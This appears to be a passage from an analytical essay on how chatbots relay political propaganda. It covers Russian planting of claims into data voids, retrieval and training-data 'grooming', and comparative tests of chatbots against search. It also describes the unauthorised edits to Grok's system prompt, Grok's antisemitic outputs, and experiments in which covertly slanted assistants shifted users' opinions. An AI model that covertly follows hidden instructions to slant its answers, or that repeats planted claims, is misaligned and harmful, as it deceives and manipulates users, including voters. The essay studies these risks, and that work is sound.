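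The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and could reach far more people than a social media post. The first part is plausible, but the case provides no evidence for the second. The 850,000 views were on X, and there is no public count of how many people asked a chatbot about the accusation. Anyone who did had probably heard the rumour already, so the chatbots are more likely to have confirmed the story for people trying to check it than to have introduced it to new people. That might be worse, because voters are supposed to check such claims.

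### How a planted claim becomes an answer

When someone asks a chatbot with web access about the news, software turns the question into a search and fetches a few matching pages, which the model then summarizes. If the only pages on the subject are false, the model can summarize them accurately and still give the user false information.

Researchers call this gap a data void, meaning that people are asking a question that reliable sources have not yet answered. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News the day after the video appeared and found no report on the accusation from an established outlet. Talarico had taught at the school around the time in question, so a search would have confirmed the checkable parts of the story.

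Storm-1516 usually fills such gaps in stages. According to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), a throwaway account or a paid stranger posts the fake, websites that imitate news outlets republish it as a report, and Russian state media and embassies then spread it. The republished reports are the sort of page that a chatbot retrieves, although the operation used this method before chatbots mattered much and may not have been aiming at them in October.

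Repetition also makes a claim look corroborated. Decode39, a news site, describes a false report that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the Tisza river to avoid the draft. Eleven sites in the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network carried it. In a hurried summary, these copies of one report might be mistaken for eleven independent sources.

Planted text can also get into the data from which developers train a model, which some researchers call "grooming". This works far more slowly, because developers have to train and release a new model before the text has any effect. The Talarico answers came within a day, so they almost certainly came from search. A study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), gives better evidence that training data can slant a model. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers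 asked in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can therefore slant a model's answers without planting text.

### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

The Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. But when academics later put debunked Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, only 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. They concluded that data voids explained the failures better than deliberate grooming did.

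Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions used in the tests. NewsGuard's prompts include leading questions and requests a propagandist might make. These test safeguards fairly, but they are a poor guide to what ordinary users see. In January 2026, NewsGuard still found that 11 AI tools repeated false claims about controversial news topics more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard attributes only part of the problem to grooming. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, argues that the only coverage of a story that AI models can reach often comes from unreliable sites.

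The most useful test compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, although Google's summaries were mostly right and most of Microsoft Bing's were not.

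By this measure chatbots do better than search engines, at least for stories that fact-checkers have had time to investigate. The two results are compatible because all 15 stories already had a NewsGuard fact check, while the Talarico video was less than a day old when the tools got it wrong. NPR also cites a working paper that found more errors where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

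Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the 25% failure rate as the share of all political answers that are false. It is less reassuring about elections, because a video that gets 850,000 views can make a rare question common within a day.

A chatbot can't make up for missing reports by examining the video, either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. Chatbots consistently pushed back against familiar election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

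### The edits to Grok's instructions

Every conversation with a chatbot starts with a system prompt, hidden instructions for how the model should behave. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the answers for every user at once, so the chatbot's owner doesn't need to plant pages.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began answering questions about baseball salaries, television and other unrelated subjects with comments about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. According to some replies, Grok's creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. A South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary a few months earlier.

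xAI stopped the replies within hours. It explained that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, without authorisation, and had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to require a review before employees could change them, and to monitor the answers around the clock.

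In February 2025, users who inspected Grok's instructions had found an earlier edit, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after xAI had told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI apologised and blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by X users. People had written the July instructions, but the company did not intend the result.

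The less obvious effects of such changes may matter more. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Reporters could test this because xAI had started publishing the instructions. If a company kept its instructions secret, outsiders would have to infer a change from the answers and could easily mistake it for an ordinary model update.

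None of these episodes came with data on what users believed afterwards. The May edit probably persuaded very few people, because an answer about South Africa to a question about baseball looks like a malfunction. An instruction that applied only when somebody asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

A slanted chatbot answer can change a person's view, at least in the short run. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them about the slant. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, before and after discussing them with the chatbot. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a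 budget between schools, welfare, police and veterans. In both tasks, people moved towards their chatbot's slant, even when it conflicted with their own party. People who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

Slanted writing suggestions can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3 assistant that was set to favour one side and offered to complete their sentences. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to report that opinion in a survey afterwards, and most did not notice the slant.

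In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether the suggestions changed attitudes simply by exposing people to arguments. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing moved attitudes more than similar text they only read, and warning people about the bias did not remove the effect. Perhaps people become attached to a sentence once they have accepted it as their own.

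GPT-3, released in 2020, could do almost nothing by itself over a long period, so this influence does not depend on long-horizon autonomy. However, these experiments measured opinions immediately, on topics where many people have no settled view. They are much stronger evidence that a slanted assistant could affect a vote on an unfamiliar ballot measure than that it could turn a committed Republican into a Democrat.

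In these experiments, people were working on the subject the assistant was slanted about, unlike most users of the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment. An owner who wanted influence would therefore do better to slant answers to political questions than to bring politics into answers about travel.

### Reach without planning by the model

In both routes, the AI only has to answer the question it is asked. The aim comes from Storm-1516 or an employee with access to the system prompt. Users come to the chatbot to talk, whereas an advertiser would struggle to draw them into a conversation.

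Fact-checkers, journalists and users caught every case described here, but cases that nobody caught could not have been included, and the number of subtler changes that went unnoticed is unknown. A defender of the coupling claim therefore can't use these cases to show that such influence is too crude to be dangerous.

More autonomy might reduce the danger from planted pages. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he asks them to look at the evidence again. An AI that spent twenty minutes on the Talarico question could have noticed that everything led back to one new account, and might have found the former pupil's denial. But more autonomy would not protect users from an owner's hidden instructions, because a model that is better at long tasks may also be better at following those instructions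 without telling the user.
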